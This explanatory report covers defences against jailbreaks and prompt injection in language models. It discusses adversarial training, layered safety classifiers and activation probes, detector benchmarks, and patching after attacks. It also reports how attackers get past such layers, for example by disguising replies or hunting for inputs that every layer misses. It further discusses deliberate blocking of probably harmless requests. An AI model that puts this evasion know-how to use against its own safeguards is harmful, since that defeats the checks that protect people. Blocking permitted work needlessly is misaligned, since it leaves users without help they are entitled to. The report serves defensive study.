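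By July 2026, OpenAI was using an attacker called GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The company told The Hacker News (2026) that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, after training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. It also reports that instructions hidden in material an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions of GPT-5.6.

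The 0.05% figure was measured with the same attacker that supplied the training attacks. The Go programs also did well against adversaries they had trained on, then lost to new ones. A stronger test would use a new attacker, trained from a different starting point against the finished GPT-5.6. Until someone runs that test, the gain is unproven against that kind of attacker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several exchanges and limited in attacks that use images, so OpenAI relies on human testers for both.

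OpenAI ran new rounds of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers. This is closer to the Go researchers' method, although the attackers come from the same company as the model. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

A failure rate of 3% per attack would still help an attacker who can keep trying. SuperAlign, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single prompt injection against an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards.

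## Safeguards added outside the trained model

Some attacks still work after adversarial training, so developers of the strongest models also run separate safety classifiers that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier only has to detect harmful text, so developers can retrain it in days or weeks without changing the main model, which has to be useful on every subject and refuse only a few kinds of request. This avoids the risk that retraining the main model will disturb its other abilities.

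A classifier can also keep working after the main model has failed to refuse. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says its classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them. An attacker then needs a single input that defeats both systems.

### Two layers that each miss 5%

The protection from two layers depends on how often they fail together:

share that passes both = share that passes one × share of those that also pass the other

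If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, 0.25% of attacks (5% × 5%) pass both, and an attacker needs 400 attempts on average instead of the 20 needed against one safeguard. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 5% still pass, the same as with one safeguard.

Attackers look for inputs that both safeguard layers miss, because only those get through. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a disguise that neither layer recognises, and that each layer independently misses about 4% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 5% of attacks overall, and about 1.2% pass both. But an attacker who finds the disguise and uses only that will succeed every time.

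Layers make fewer of the same errors when they work differently. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared two separate classifiers with a probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activations. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

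### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Ordinary traffic contains few examples of the most dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generates such examples from written rules. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibit help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these texts, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds a pool of harmless text and automatically generated attacks. To cover a new danger, Anthropic changes the rules and generates new data.

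One classifier checks the user's input. After each token the model writes, a second classifier estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that would make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test did not show that a usable product could be this secure.

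Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to see what each layer contributed. The classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than safety training did, at least on these prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers.

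An improved classifier for chemical weapons cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, so how often users are wrongly refused depends heavily on how many subjects a classifier covers.

#### The public challenge

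In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants then succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

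The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice would struggle to judge, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. But the challenge lasted only a week, and a real attacker can take longer.

#### The later version

The early classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could evade them by making the model disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute, so they added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

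In the final version, the probe does this screening. It is cheap because it takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed. In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed on about 5.5%. For those exchanges, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score unfinished ones. A harmful and a harmless exchange may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the points where the probe's estimate of harm was highest, which lets it score a harmless opening as harmless.

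A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
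| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain, because at the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

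Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, but this compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. In the newer tests, the earlier design refused 0.073% of harmless queries, which makes the reduction about a third.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* also succeeded against deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

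### Fable 5's safety margin

Many cybersecurity requests are useful to both attackers and defenders, so a classifier cannot cleanly separate the two uses. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories for Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
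| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores danger from 0 to 1, and disguising a harmful request lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would let the request through, but a threshold of 0.3 would still block it. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. Neither threshold would block the harmful request if the disguise lowered its score to 0.2.

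Because of the margin, some successful jailbreaks unlock only requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow, so they gain an attacker very little. Anthropic says the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension was one of these.

When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it and the user receives a notice. At launch, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the system initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. Diverted biology requests fell by about 85%, although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives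 no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made attacks easier.

Three other layers support the classifiers: access controls, the model's own safety training and offline monitoring. Access controls give approved organisations a version with fewer restrictions, which avoids relying on the classifiers to identify genuine security researchers. Offline monitoring checks for misuse after the fact, and Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring matters most against people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks, as the missile developers in Yemen did, because a classifier may find nothing to block in any single task.

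### Missed attacks and false alarms

Even small false-alarm rates matter because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and a classifier catches 95% of attacks. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, or more than 500 for each attack it catches. With a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500 harmless requests, or roughly five for each attack caught.

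In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured missed attacks and false alarms in detectors that read a model's internal signals, including their own detector, MTK. They set each detector to raise false alarms on about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. They then tested it with adaptive attacks and with harmless prompts that look malicious, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

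| Detector | Standard attacks caught | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 7B | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna 7B | False alarms on suspicious-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 2% |

SelfDefend, which uses a language model as the detector, caught 99% of standard attacks but raised false alarms on 55% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. When Zhang and colleagues added similar prompts to its training data, false alarms fell to 26% and it still caught 99% of attacks. The same change to SaP's training data reduced its detection rate from 73% to 41%. Raising a detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

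The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, unlike outsiders attacking a closed service, and the models are small and old. MTK's result also needs independent testing. MTK's score depends on rankings, which an attacker cannot optimise directly, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack an approximation. An attack using a better approximation might be more effective.

The adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna manipulated internal signals. Anthropic's claim that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output may still hold for attackers who see only text. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps protect a probe.

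### Layers around open-weight models

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* describes a defence that needs no training. It combines Spotlighting with a safety reminder and has the model review its own reply in a fresh context before releasing it. In testing, the attacker had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Harmless requests refused |
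|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, so over-refusal would be lower in ordinary use. Changing the input caused most of the wrongful refusals. Reviewing the reply provided most of the layered defence's advantage over a single input defence, so a combination with fewer wrongful refusals may be possible.

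Adding a second input defence to the first helped little. On Qwen, the adaptive attacker beat the safety reminder on 60% of all requests, and on 73% of those where it also beat Spotlighting. If the two defences had failed independently, both figures would have been 60%, so their failures overlap moderately. The attacker wrote separate prompts for each defence, so the figures do not measure how often a single prompt would beat both.

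An earlier design saved effort by applying the defence only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage system has the same potential weakness, because its stronger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe passes.

All of these layers are software that runs outside the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can require every request to pass through them, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them, however good the classifier is.

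### Patching after an attack

Developers who cannot stop every new jailbreak can still try to block similar attacks after seeing the first one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six types of jailbreak against three models, each protected by an input classifier. They took one successful example of each type, had a language model write many similar attacks, and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold for altered versions. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests.

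Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, so the 15-fold reduction does not show how well the patch would work against someone who studied it. The method also depends on the developer noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise harmful replies after sending them, but a private user has no reason to report a working jailbreak, and a disguised reply may escape review.

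A detailed report from Amazon helped Anthropic patch the Fable 5 jailbreak. To receive more such reports, Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A patch does not remove harmful answers that attackers already have. If an attacker collects 50 a day and the developer responds after three days, the attacker keeps 150.

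### Whether layers close the gap

Classifiers do not close the gap between training and adaptive attack, because they too learn from a limited set of examples and attackers can search for what those examples omit. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat each of the four filters they tested at least 71% of the time. A better argument for layered safeguards is that they make attacks harder. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aims to make the remaining ones require so much time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

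The evidence supports this more modest aim for closed services. FAR.AI searched known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which have such layers. Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two classifier-evading jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability, and UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.6 apparently did not reduce that model's ability.

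Partial protection can matter a great deal when an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a multi-step process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting full detail every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because the same method works at nearly every step.

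Layered safeguards protect best against long harmful projects, which give a developer many requests to examine and time to intervene. They protect less well against someone who needs a single answer, since that person can get it before anyone notices the jailbreak.
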